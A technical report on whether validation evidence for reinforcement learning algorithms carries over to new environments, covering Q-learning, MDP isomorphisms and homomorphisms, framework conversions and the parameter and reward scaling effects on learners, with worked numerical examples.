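# Reusing reinforcement learning algorithms in new environments without re-validating them

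## What is reused when a learning algorithm moves, and what was checked before?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and industrial control. People who have tested an RL program in one setting and found it well behaved often want to use it in another, and are tempted to skip retesting because it takes time and wears out machines. Whether the first tests still apply depends on exactly what moves to the new setting and what those tests measured.

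### States, actions and rewards

The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A common teaching example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1, and if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards and has to estimate what it needs from experience.

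A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest possible expected return, where the return is the total reward from a run. Most work counts later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0.5 it adds only 0.25, so an agent with a low discount factor will prefer smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones.

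### One learning rule, step by step

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest learning algorithms. In its tabular form it keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry is an estimate of the return that the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then adds to r the discounted value of the best entry for s′, and moves the old entry some way towards this sum:

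Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, fixes how far the entry moves.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, works through the rule on a strip of three cells with an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 1, and every table entry starts at 0. In the first run, the table stays at zero until the agent steps down out of the third cell and collects the reward. The entry for "down" in that cell becomes 0 + 1 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 1. The reward then affects one cell further back in each run. In the second run, the agent steps down from the second cell to the third, and the entry for that move becomes 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.9. In the third run,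 the entry for "down" in the first cell becomes 0.81.

With a step size of 0.5, the same experience would have left 0.5 in the third cell after one run and 0.225 in the second cell after two. The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer fixes before learning starts, and so are the initial entries. Some designers start every entry at the highest possible return, so that each action the agent tries falls short of its entry and the agent moves on to the others. That starting value depends on the size of the rewards, and therefore on the environment.

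The agent also needs to explore, because an action it never tries may be the best one. The usual method, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Murphy compares it with Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated reward. Suppose there are two actions and ε is 0.1. The ε-greedy agent takes the worse action 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. If the temperature, which controls randomness, is 1, a Boltzmann agent takes the worse action 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. Two agents with identical tables may therefore differ in how often they take an action they estimate to be much worse.

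In large problems a table would need too many entries, so a neural network estimates the values instead, and its size and shape must also be chosen. The learning algorithm, or learner, consists of the update rule, settings, network design and way of exploring.

### Four things that can move

Research on transfer, the reuse of what an agent learned on one task to speed up learning on another, helps distinguish a learning algorithm from what it learns. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lazaric, 2012) defines a learning algorithm as a mapping from knowledge to a solution. The knowledge comprises samples of experience, a representation of the problem, and parameters such as the step size. The solution is, for instance, a table of values or a policy.

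An engineer who moves the learning algorithm copies the mapping and its settings, resets the table and trains from scratch, so both the samples and the resulting policy come from the new environment. An engineer who moves the trained policy copies one output of the mapping. Taylor and Stone's *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that learns a policy in one maze and then uses it in a second maze with slightly different walls. If the policy stays frozen there, the engineer has to worry about whether it still fits, including whether it competently pursues a goal nobody intended (goal misgeneralisation). If training continues, the learning algorithm has moved too.

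A reward function can also be moved to a new environment, where it can cause trouble even when the learner works perfectly. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 for a can, −3 for a rescue and nothing for waiting, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each search has a one-in-ten chance of draining the battery from high to low, or from low to flat, and otherwise leaves its level unchanged. In an office where a search finds half a can on average, the best policy on a low battery is to recharge. In an office where a search finds three cans, the best policy is to keep searching, even though one such search in ten ends with a rescue. The −3 penalty is large enough to discourage searching on a low battery in the first office but not in the second. Rewards can also fail more simply, as in Murphy's example of a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch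 it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Finally, people reuse evidence. They treat a test report from the source environment, where somebody validated the learner, as a reason to trust a system in the target environment, where it will run next. The standard classifications leave this out. Lazaric sorts what is transferred into samples, representations and parameters. *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2023) lists data, models of the environment's dynamics, models of its reward, value functions and policies. Taylor and Stone add items such as multi-step actions and extra rewards that guide learning. These surveys focus on what helps an agent learn faster or score higher. Evidence does neither, and people usually don't record that they have reused it, since all it takes is reading the old report and deciding not to test again.

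### Why a well-behaved policy says little about its learner

When people reuse a learning algorithm in a new environment, the reports they rely on are often about policies, because a finished policy is easy to test. But if the algorithm will learn from scratch there, they want to know how the algorithm will behave.

A small grid world shows how much the two can differ. The agent has to walk from a start square to a goal square, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Two algorithms are run on this task, Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa. Q-learning updates its table with the value of the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows,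 and Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best behaviour while following a different one.

With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of a cliff, but its random steps keep making it fall. On each square beside the edge, it has a one in forty chance of taking a random step down, so over ten such squares it falls in more than one run out of five. Sarsa's estimates account for its own random steps, so it takes a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward while it learns. If the designer instead gradually lowers ε to zero, both algorithms end up following the shortest path, and without random steps they never fall.

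A test of only the two finished policies would correctly give them the same score, but that score would not count the falls during training. If either learner starts again, even on the same cliff, it begins with an empty table and has to fall off the edge to learn where the edge is.

Murphy warns that RL experiments can vary so much between runs that valid conclusions are hard to draw. An agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from next, so a lucky or unlucky start can affect all its later learning, and a single good policy may be the best of many that the same learner could have produced. In Lazaric's terms, testing a policy checks the mapping's output for one set of samples, whereas a claim about the learner covers its outputs for all the samples it might meet, including the different ones in the target environment. Supporting that claim requires running the learner from scratch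 many times and recording what it does throughout each run, preferably in more than one environment.

The reverse inference also fails. A learning algorithm with excellent average results can still produce a bad policy on a particular run, so anyone who plans to deploy that policy has to test it.

### Performance and safety

Validation means gathering evidence that a learner has a stated property, for example performance or safety, under stated conditions. Performance covers the return the learner reaches and how quickly it reaches it. For reuse, safety covers limits on what the agent does during and after learning, such as how often it falls, how much current it draws, and which rooms it stays out of.

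Most of the evidence in the transfer literature is about performance. Taylor and Stone describe five measures of success, all based on reward or speed, including the agent's initial score in the new task, its final score and the time it needs to reach a set level. Wulfmeier and colleagues name safety, robustness and interpretability as possible further measures, but they concentrate on performance, data and computation.

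Good performance does not imply safety. The robot in the second office earns the highest return available, but somebody still has to fetch it regularly. A penalty in the reward discourages an agent from crossing a limit, but a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty.

A proof that an algorithm eventually performs well does not show that it is safe while learning. Murphy gives the standard result that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. On the cliff, the first condition requires the agent to keep stepping over the edge.

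Good experimental practice also differs between the two properties. For comparing performance across games or tasks of unequal difficulty, Murphy repeats the recommendation to report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, because a few extreme scores can distort an ordinary average. This is sensible for finding which learner usually scores higher, but it discards the worst quarter of the results, which are needed to judge how bad the results can get.

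### A priori and in-situ transfer

This report uses two working terms, neither established in the field, to distinguish how people justify reusing a learner. A priori transfer is reuse whose justification is complete before the learner runs in the target environment. In-situ transfer is reuse in which people establish the learner's behaviour by adapting or testing it in that environment.

A heating controller might learn when to switch on a boiler. If the manufacturer replaces its Celsius sensor with a Fahrenheit one and adds a line of code that converts each reading back, engineers can show without testing it in a house that the learner receives the same numbers as before, apart from rounding. This is a priori transfer, and formal mappings between tasks extend the same kind of argument to less obvious cases. If the same controller moves to an old house where thick stone walls delay the heat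 by hours, no conversion makes that house equivalent to the test house. The installer instead uses in-situ transfer, letting the controller learn in the house, keeping the old thermostat connected to take over below 16 degrees, and signing off after two weeks of readings.

In philosophy, "a priori" describes knowledge that does not depend on experience. The working definition here concerns only timing, so a simulator test counts as part of an a priori case if the engineers finish it before the learner enters the real environment. This distinction also differs from the one Wulfmeier and colleagues draw between using transferred knowledge without further training, often called zero-shot transfer, and adapting it in the target environment. They measure zero-shot success by the agent's initial performance in the target environment, which requires running the agent there. Zero-shot transfer can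 therefore be a priori or not, depending on whether the justification comes before the agent runs there.

Copying a learner with its old settings and assuming it will work has no justification before the move and no check after it, so it is neither kind. In-situ transfer at least includes the check, but the learner has to act in the new environment before anyone knows how it behaves there. The people responsible therefore need some way to keep its early mistakes small, as the old thermostat does in the stone house.

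## When are two ways of formalising a task equivalent for a learner?

The engineer who converts Fahrenheit readings back to Celsius can justify in advance reusing the heating controller, because the learner receives the converted readings and so has the same task as before. Extending that argument to less obvious cases requires a definition of "the same task", and researchers have proposed several. The strictest guarantees that a learner will behave identically in both tasks, while the loosest guarantees only that if one learner does better than another in one task, it will also do better in the other.

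### Tasks that differ only in names

Two MDPs are isomorphic if renaming the states and actions of one turns it into the other. Formally, a one-to-one map f pairs each state s of the first MDP with a state f(s) of the second. For each state s, a further one-to-one map gₛ pairs the actions available in s with those available in f(s). The maps must satisfy

P′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

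for all states s and s′ and all actions a, where P gives the probability of moving to s′ and R the expected reward. The two MDPs must also share a discount factor.

If a tabular Q-learner starts with every entry at 0 and chooses at random between tied actions, its table in the second MDP starts as a renamed copy of its table in the first. It therefore picks each action with the same probability as that action's counterpart, and the environment returns the same reward and the counterpart state with the same probability. After the update, the second table is still a renamed copy of the first. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so each possible training run in one MDP has an equally likely counterpart in the other. This means the learner's average score, the spread of its scores and how often it falls off a cliff while learning are the same in both. An engineer who can prove that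 the MDPs are isomorphic doesn't need to test these properties again.

The proof applies only if the learner treats names as mere labels. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, or a neural network that uses a state's number as a quantity, may act differently after states or actions are renamed.

An isomorphism between two MDPs preserves how often a robot visits each state, but whether a visit does harm depends on facts that the MDP leaves out. Anyone who reuses a safety result therefore also has to confirm that the map pairs harmful states with harmful states. Suppose a cleaning robot has passed its tests in a flat with two empty side rooms, and spends most of its time in the left one. In a second flat with the same layout, a baby sleeps in the left room. If the baby changes neither the rewards nor the robot's movements, the two MDPs are isomorphic, and the robot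 will enter the baby's room exactly as often as it entered the empty left room in the first flat.

### Merging states that make no difference

Environments are rarely exact copies of each other. More often, they differ in details that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall. Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, remove such details by grouping states into blocks so that, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given block. If the states in each block also give the same reward for each action, the grouping is a bisimulation, and each block can serve as a single state of a smaller MDP.

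*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a room of dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can ignore the wallpaper and keep only the position and dirtiness of each dish. A version with numbers shows what has to match. Suppose a robot has one dirty plate, and a screen on the wall shows blue or green. The robot can scrub or wait. Cleaning the plate earns 1 and ends the run, while waiting leaves the plate dirty and earns nothing. If the robot scrubs while the screen is blue, the plate comes clean with probability 0.6. With probability 0.3 the plate stays dirty and the screen stays blue, and with probability 0.1 the plate stays dirty and the screen turns green. If the robot scrubs while the screen is green, the plate comes clean with probability 0.6, and otherwise the plate stays dirty and the screen stays green.

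The two dirty states have different probabilities of leading to a blue or a green screen. But the total probability that the plate stays dirty is 0.4 in both, and the expected reward for scrubbing is 0.6 in both, so they merge into one state, "dirty". With a discount factor of 0.9, the value v of scrubbing until the plate is clean satisfies

v = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × v

which gives v = 0.9375. Solving the original MDP with the two dirty states kept apart gives 0.9375 for each of them.

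The same idea can relate a source environment to a target environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* defines two MDPs as bisimilar if merging states in each produces isomorphic MDPs. For example, a kitchen with a screen and a kitchen with a plain white wall are bisimilar if scrubbing works equally well in both.

Bisimulation keeps the names of actions fixed, which sometimes prevents it from merging states that could sensibly be merged. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a charger in the middle one. From the left cell, the action "right" reaches the charger with probability 0.8. From the right cell, "right" runs into a wall, and "left" reaches the charger with probability 0.8. The two end cells are mirror images of the same problem, but a bisimulation cannot merge them because "right" has different effects in each.

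Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's method to symmetries of this kind, borrowing the concept of a homomorphism from the theory of finite-state automata. An MDP homomorphism consists of a map f on states and, for each state, a map gₛ on actions, but unlike in an isomorphism several states or actions may share one image. The maps must satisfy

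P′(u | f(s), gₛ(a)) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all s′ with f(s′) = u

R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

In the corridor, f sends both end cells to one state, "off the charger". The left cell's action map sends "right" to "towards" and "left" to "away", and the right cell's map does the reverse. If every action map gₛ leaves the action names unchanged, the homomorphism reduces to a bisimulation, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes.

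### What a merger guarantees, and for whom

A policy for the smaller MDP can be "lifted" for use in the larger one. In each original state s, the lifted policy gives the actions that gₛ maps to a given abstract action the same total probability that the small policy gives to that abstract action. In the corridor, a policy that always moves "towards" becomes one that goes right from the left cell and left from the right cell. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates Ravindran and Barto's theorem that lifting an optimal policy for the smaller MDP gives an optimal policy for the larger one. It also gives a later result, that every lifted policy, optimal or not, has the same value as the policy it was lifted from.

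Some later work uses weaker conditions. For example, *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines two Markov chains as homomorphic if their value functions are linearly related. The aim is that a policy that is optimal after merging states remains optimal in the original problem.

All of these guarantees are about policies. A learner that trains from scratch may do much more damage in the larger MDP than in the smaller one. Suppose the kitchen screen shows ten colours instead of two, and there is a new action, flinging the plate into the sink, that always breaks it. The learner keeps a separate table row for each state, tries each action once in every row and then avoids any that broke a plate. It breaks one plate in the merged MDP but may break ten if the colours are kept apart, because what it learns under the blue screen doesn't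 affect its estimate for the green one. The best policy and its value are the same in both MDPs. A test report from the plain white kitchen would therefore be right about the policy the learner ends up with, but could understate the number of plates broken in training by a factor of ten.

If the engineer knows the maps, she can fix this by placing f between the environment and the learner, so that the learner receives only "dirty" or "clean" and never the colour. The two kitchens are then the same MDP for the learner, and its training runs have the same probabilities in both. For a homomorphism she also has to translate the learner's actions, turning "towards" into "left" or "right" according to the cell.

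Finding the maps is the hard part. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the symmetries of a given MDP is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their node labels. They regard this as partly good news, since existing programs for the graph problem perform well in the average case. But their method needs a complete description of the MDP, and an engineer moving a learner seldom has one for the new environment. Estimating the probabilities from data cannot establish exact equivalence, because no finite number of scrubbed plates can prove that two success rates are equal. Exact equivalence therefore has to follow from how the environment was built, as it does with the thermometer. Environments that are only similar call for bounds on the error instead.

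### Converting agents between frameworks

An isomorphism or a homomorphism relates two particular MDPs, but researchers also formalise reinforcement learning itself in different ways. They disagree about whether agents may act at random, which numbers can serve as rewards, and whether the agent or the environment moves first. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask whether these choices matter. They imagine a lab that publishes agents designed for one formalisation and a factory that must convert them to another. If the lab announces an agent that outperforms all its earlier ones, the question is whether it must still outperform them after they have all been converted.

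They define a framework as a set of agents, a set of environments and a function V, where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. In their concrete frameworks, an agent is a rule that takes the history so far, including the rewards, and returns the next action or a probability for each action. Q-learning with fixed settings is such a rule, because the history determines its Q-table. The results therefore apply to learners as well as to finished policies.

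A transformation from the lab's framework to the factory's consists of two maps that run in opposite directions. One sends each lab agent π forward to a factory agent π\*. The other sends each factory environment μ backward to a lab environment, written μ° here. The central requirement, which Alexander and Pedersen call faithfulness, is that for all lab agents π and ρ and every factory environment μ,

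V′(π\*, μ) < V′(ρ\*, μ) exactly when V(π, μ°) < V(ρ, μ°)

where V′ is the factory's scoring function. The environments go backward because the factory has its own environments and needs agents for them. In the natural case, π\* is the original agent inside a wrapper, a piece of code that translates everything passing between it and the factory. The original agent then receives what some lab environment would have sent, and that lab environment is μ°. Two more conditions exclude empty cases: some factory environment must give different scores to two converted agents, and some converted agent must have different scores in two factory environments.

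In their example, a lab's rewards can be any integer, while a factory's can only be even integers. The wrapper divides every reward by 2 before passing it to the agent. The environment μ° doubles the rewards in the history it receives, feeds the result to μ, and halves the reward that μ returns. If the factory's rewards are 2, 0 and 4, the agent inside the wrapper receives 1, 0 and 2, for a total of 3 instead of 6. Every agent's total is halved, so their ranking doesn't change. Multiplying by 2 instead of dividing gives a transformation in the other direction, so the two frameworks are equivalent, as most people would expect.

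Faithfulness compares agents in one environment at a time. To rank them overall, Alexander and Pedersen treat the environments as voters. Each one votes for the agent that scores higher in it, or for a tie. There may be infinitely many voters, so instead of counting votes, they fix in advance which sets of environments are majorities. The empty set is not a majority, and adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority. If a set is not a majority, the voters outside it form one. The voters that two majorities have in common must also form a majority. This last rule fails in ordinary elections, where two groups of 51 voters out of 100 may share only two people, but it ensures that if π beats ρ and ρ beats σ, then π beats σ. Mathematicians call such a system of majorities an ultrafilter.

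Under their preservation theorem, any such system among the factory's environments has a matching system among the lab's. A set of lab environments is a majority in the matching system if it contains the counterparts of some factory majority. Then π ranks no higher than ρ under the matching system exactly when π\* ranks no higher than ρ\* in the factory.

This answers the question about the new agent if the lab measured "outperforms" in the matching way, which it almost certainly did not. Lab environments that correspond to nothing in the factory don't affect the result, even if the lab's announcement features them prominently. The margin in each environment doesn't matter either, so an agent can win the election by scoring one point more in a majority of environments and a million points less in the rest. Unless a single environment decides every election, no finite set of environments is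 a majority, so an agent could come first on all fifty of a lab's benchmark tasks and still lose.

### Twelve conversions

Alexander and Pedersen then compare four frameworks that differ only in whether agents and environments are deterministic or stochastic (able to act at random). They conclude that, of the twelve possible conversions from one framework to another, five exist and seven do not.

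| From ↓ to → | Deterministic agents, deterministic environments | Deterministic agents, stochastic environments | Stochastic agents, deterministic environments | Stochastic agents, stochastic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agents, deterministic environments | – | no | yes | no |
| Deterministic agents, stochastic environments | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Stochastic agents, deterministic environments | no | no | – | no |
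| Stochastic agents, stochastic environments | no | no | yes | – |

The five conversions that exist barely change the agents or environments. A deterministic agent already counts as a stochastic one that gives a single action probability 1, and a deterministic environment likewise counts as a stochastic one. Each conversion takes agents from the old framework to the new one and environments from the new framework to the old one, so this works when the new framework permits at least as much randomness in agents as the old one and no more randomness in environments. For example, an agent designed for unpredictable environments can run unmodified in predictable ones. The conversions also preserve ratios, so an agent that scores twice as much as another still does so afterwards.

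No two of the four frameworks can be converted into each other in both directions. Theoretical work mostly assumes that agents and environments are both stochastic, but real programs often use pseudo-random numbers, which are generated deterministically. By this standard, theorists and programmers often work in frameworks that are not equivalent.

The proof that stochastic agents and environments do not convert to deterministic ones relies on mixtures. If a transformation existed, some factory environment μ would give different scores to two converted agents, and by faithfulness the original agents, π and ρ, would have different scores in μ°. Say π scores 0 there and ρ scores 1. For any fraction w, there is a stochastic agent that in effect chooses at the start to act as ρ with probability w and as π otherwise, so its expected score is w. Now take the mixtures with w = 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5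 and so on, rising forever but staying below 1/2, and one more with w = 3/4. By faithfulness, the converted versions must have strictly rising scores in μ, all below the score of the converted 3/4 mixture. But a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment with integer rewards has an integer score. Integers cannot strictly rise forever and stay below a fixed integer, so the transformation cannot exist.

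The contradiction depends on different integers being at least 1 apart. If totals could be fractions, infinitely many could fit below the limit. Alexander and Pedersen say they do not know whether their result holds when rewards can be any rational number. The difficulty looks smaller in their own set-up, because the environment can send only finitely many different signals. Finitely many rational rewards have a common denominator, and multiplying every reward by it makes every total an integer. Discounting is a more serious obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that collects 1 on each of its first n steps has a return of 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which keeps rising as n grows but never reaches 10. Most practical work uses discounted returns, so this proof does not apply to it as it stands.

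### A gap in the negative results

Alexander and Pedersen mix environments instead of agents to show that the fully deterministic framework does not convert to the fully stochastic one. The key step compares one agent's scores in two different environments, but faithfulness covers only comparisons between two agents in the same environment.

The gap matters because a conversion that meets the stated conditions does exist. It uses two fixed agents, Red and Blue, that score differently in at least one stochastic environment. Every deterministic agent whose first move is "left" becomes Red, and every other deterministic agent becomes Blue. Each stochastic environment becomes a deterministic one that gives a reward of 1 for opening with "left" if Red does better in the original, a reward of 1 for any other first move if Blue does better, and no reward otherwise. The rankings then agree in every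 environment, as faithfulness requires. Four of the seven negative results follow from the proof about mixed agents and hold, but the other three rest on the flawed step.

In a longer version of the paper, Alexander and Pedersen impose stricter conditions on conversions, which they call translations. A converted agent's response to any history may depend on only finitely many of the original agent's responses, and no finite part of a converted agent's behaviour may determine all the rest. This excludes the trick with Red and Blue, because a single response that differs between the two determines all the others. Under the stricter conditions they get the same pattern of five and seven, using an argument that compares agents only within one environment.

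The longer version also has a negative result about rewards that is closer to everyday reuse. No translation carries deterministic agents designed for rewards that are never negative to a framework that allows any integer reward, provided that the new framework has a rich enough supply of environments. In an environment with negative rewards, one can arrange an infinite series of converted agents, each scoring lower than the one before, which is impossible when totals cannot go below zero. Whole numbers and even numbers, however, are interchangeable as rewards.

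### What the factory still does not know

Even from a perfectly faithful conversion, the factory learns only which of two agents will score higher. A faithful conversion could turn agents that score 90 and 80 in μ° into agents that score −400 and −900 in μ, and the factory would want neither. The Red and Blue conversion preserves even less, because it keeps only what follows from the original agent's opening move, so a lab report that an agent never drives into people would give the factory no information about Red.

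If an engineer tried to repair this by replacing total reward with a safety score, such as the negative of the number of falls, faithfulness would preserve only which learner falls less often. To know whether either learner stays within a limit of five falls, she would need the scores themselves to carry over.

She also needs to know which environment the lab used for the original test. Faithfulness connects μ with one lab environment, μ°. If the lab validated its learner in a different one, the conversion doesn't link that test to the factory floor, and the lab would have to build μ° and test there. Alexander and Pedersen call their paper a "tentative initial step" and ask researchers to say which version of reinforcement learning they mean.

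In the even-integer example, the learner's behaviour and its ranking both carry over because the wrapper gives the learner the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as it would get in μ°. An engineer who wants to skip retesting has to prove that her own wrapper does the same for an environment in which somebody has already tested the learner.

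## Which changes of representation alter what a learner does?

Engineers often change how a task is presented to a learner without meaning to change the task. They rescale a reward, run a controller at a higher rate, or write a policy's parameters in different units. The best policy usually stays the same, but the learner may explore differently, learn more slowly, or settle on a worse policy. Earlier test results may therefore no longer apply.

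A learner is invariant to a change of representation if, from matching starting conditions, it acts with the same probabilities before and after the change. Invariance depends on both the learner and the change. For example, renaming the states may not affect a learner that is very sensitive to the size of its rewards.

### Renamed states

Renaming states can change what a neural network learns, because the network does arithmetic on the numbers used as names. It doesn't affect a tabular learner, for the reason given in the argument about isomorphic MDPs.

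The simplest possible "network" has one weight w and estimates the value of room number n as w × n. After each visit it adjusts the weight by

w ← w + α (target − w × n) × n

Suppose a learner estimates a room's value as w times the room's number. The true value is always 1, the step size α is 0.1 and w starts at 0. If the room is numbered 1, the estimate goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on towards 1. If the same room is numbered 10, the first update sets w to 1 and the estimate to 10, the second sets w to −8 and the estimate to −80, and the third takes the estimate to 730. The room's value hasn't changed, but each update now moves the estimate further from it.

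How the rooms are numbered also determines how the learner generalises. Whatever value it learns for room 1, it will estimate exactly twice that value for room 2. Larger networks generalise less crudely, and designers usually rescale their inputs, but the networks still tend to give similar estimates to inputs with similar numbers.

### The units of a policy's parameters

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. They move each parameter in the direction that raises the expected return. How a designer parameterizes the policy affects how far each step goes.

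A two-armed bandit is enough to show this. A bandit is a task with a single state, in which each action, or arm, pays out at once. Here the better arm pays 1 and the other pays 0. The policy picks the better arm with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The parameter θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the start. With a step size of 1, one exact gradient step moves θ to 0.25. The learner then picks the better arm with probability sigmoid(0.25) = 0.562.

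Suppose another engineer writes θ as 2φ and makes φ the parameter. The two forms can express the same policies, and φ also starts at 0. But the slope with respect to φ is 2p(1 − p) = 0.5, so one step moves φ to 0.5. θ is then 1, and the probability becomes sigmoid(1) = 0.731.

In general, writing θ as cφ multiplies the change in θ by c². *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) traces the problem to mismatched units in the update rule. The left side is a change in a parameter, measured in that parameter's units, while the right side is a slope, measured in reward per unit of the parameter. Changing the parameter's units therefore changes the result.

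Kakade's remedy measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. For a single parameter, the measure is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. In the bandit the slope is 1 − p for the better arm and −p for the other, so

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by F. At the start this is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, so θ moves to 1 and the probability becomes 0.731. In terms of φ, each slope doubles, so the ordinary gradient is 0.5 and F quadruples to 1. The natural gradient is then 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so φ moves to 0.5 and the probability is again 0.731.

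| Parameter | Probability of the better arm after one ordinary step | After one natural step |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.562 | 0.731 |
| φ, where θ = 2φ | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The ordinary step in φ matches the natural step only by coincidence. With θ = 3φ, the ordinary step would give 0.905, while the natural step would still give 0.731.

The agreement is exact only when one parameter is a fixed multiple of the other. If the engineer uses the probability p as the parameter, the Fisher information at the start is 1 / (p(1 − p)) = 4 and the natural step takes p from 0.5 to 0.75, slightly more than 0.731. The gap shrinks with the step size. An ordinary step in p would set the probability to 1.5, which is not a valid probability.

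With only one parameter, a designer could undo the change of units by choosing another step size, but no single step size works for several parameters in different units. Kakade tested this on a task in which a controller had to keep a noisy quantity near zero. He scaled the units of one or the other of its two policy parameters by a factor of 10. In all cases the natural gradient reached a good score about a thousand times faster than the ordinary gradient.

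But the natural-gradient curves for different units differed. Kakade attributed this to the way his Fisher matrix, the version of F for several parameters, weights each state by how often the policy visits it. This explanation is doubtful, because visits depend on the policy and not on the units of its parameters. A likelier cause is a small term, about 0.001, that he added to the matrix's diagonal at every step to stop the calculation from breaking down when policies became nearly deterministic. This term does not change with the units, so its effect depends on them. In the bandit, once p reaches 0.999, it cuts the natural step in θ from 1 to about 0.5, but to only 0.8 if the learner works in φ. A safeguard that most users would regard as a detail of the code can thus remove the natural gradient's invariance to units.

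In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) addressed this dependence of ordinary policy gradients on the choice of parameters. They measured the distance between policies by the probabilities each policy gives to whole paths through the environment. From that distance they derived a "covariant" update rule, whose steps translate correctly from one set of parameters to another.

The natural gradient is invariant, but it still learns differently from the ordinary gradient. In another of Kakade's examples, the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 1 per step or in a second state for a reward of 2. The ordinary gradient learns fastest about the state the agent visits most. The agent began by spending 80% of its time in the first state and soon became more likely to stay there, so its share of time in the second fell from 20% to about one step in ten million before it found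 the best policy. With the natural gradient, it found that policy about ten million times sooner. On a small version of Tetris, the two rules eventually reached the same score, but the ordinary gradient took much longer, so comparing only final scores would have missed the difference.

### The size of the rewards

The natural gradient corrects for a change in the policy's units but not in the reward's. If the better arm gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, the first natural gradient step moves θ to 10, and the learner then picks that arm with probability 0.99995. With an ordinary gradient step, the probability is 0.924, compared with 0.562 when the reward is 1. Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, so a designer might do it just to report rewards in cents instead of dollars.

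Some learners ignore the change completely. Suppose two Q-learners start with tables full of zeros, and the second gets ten times the reward of the first. If every entry in the second table is ten times its counterpart before an update, the second learner's new entry is

10Q + α [ 10r + γ × 10 max Q′ − 10Q ]

which is ten times the first learner's new entry. The tables start in this relation because ten times zero is zero, so they keep it throughout training. The largest entry in each row is in the same place, and two learners that always choose greedily make the same choices. The same is true of ε-greedy exploration, because its random choices ignore the entries.

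Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, depends on the size of the gaps between entries. With two actions, it takes the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

With softmax exploration at temperature 1, a learner choosing between two actions whose estimated values differ by 0.5 takes the lower-valued one 38% of the time. If rewards are ten times larger, the gap becomes 5 and the learner takes that action only 0.7% of the time. The learner with smaller rewards does much more damage if that action is dangerous, but the one with larger rewards takes much longer to discover that an estimate is wrong. Raising the temperature to 10 restores the original behaviour, provided the engineer knows to scale it with the rewards.

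With nonzero starting entries, rescaling the rewards can change what even a greedy learner does. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and another always pays 1, the step size is 1, and both entries start at 2 so that the learner will try both arms. It tries the first arm, lowers that entry to 0.5, tries the second, lowers it to 1, and stays with the second. If the rewards are multiplied by 10 but the entries still start at 2, a learner that tries the first arm first raises that entry to 5. The second arm's entry is still 2, so the learner never tries it and gets only half the available reward.

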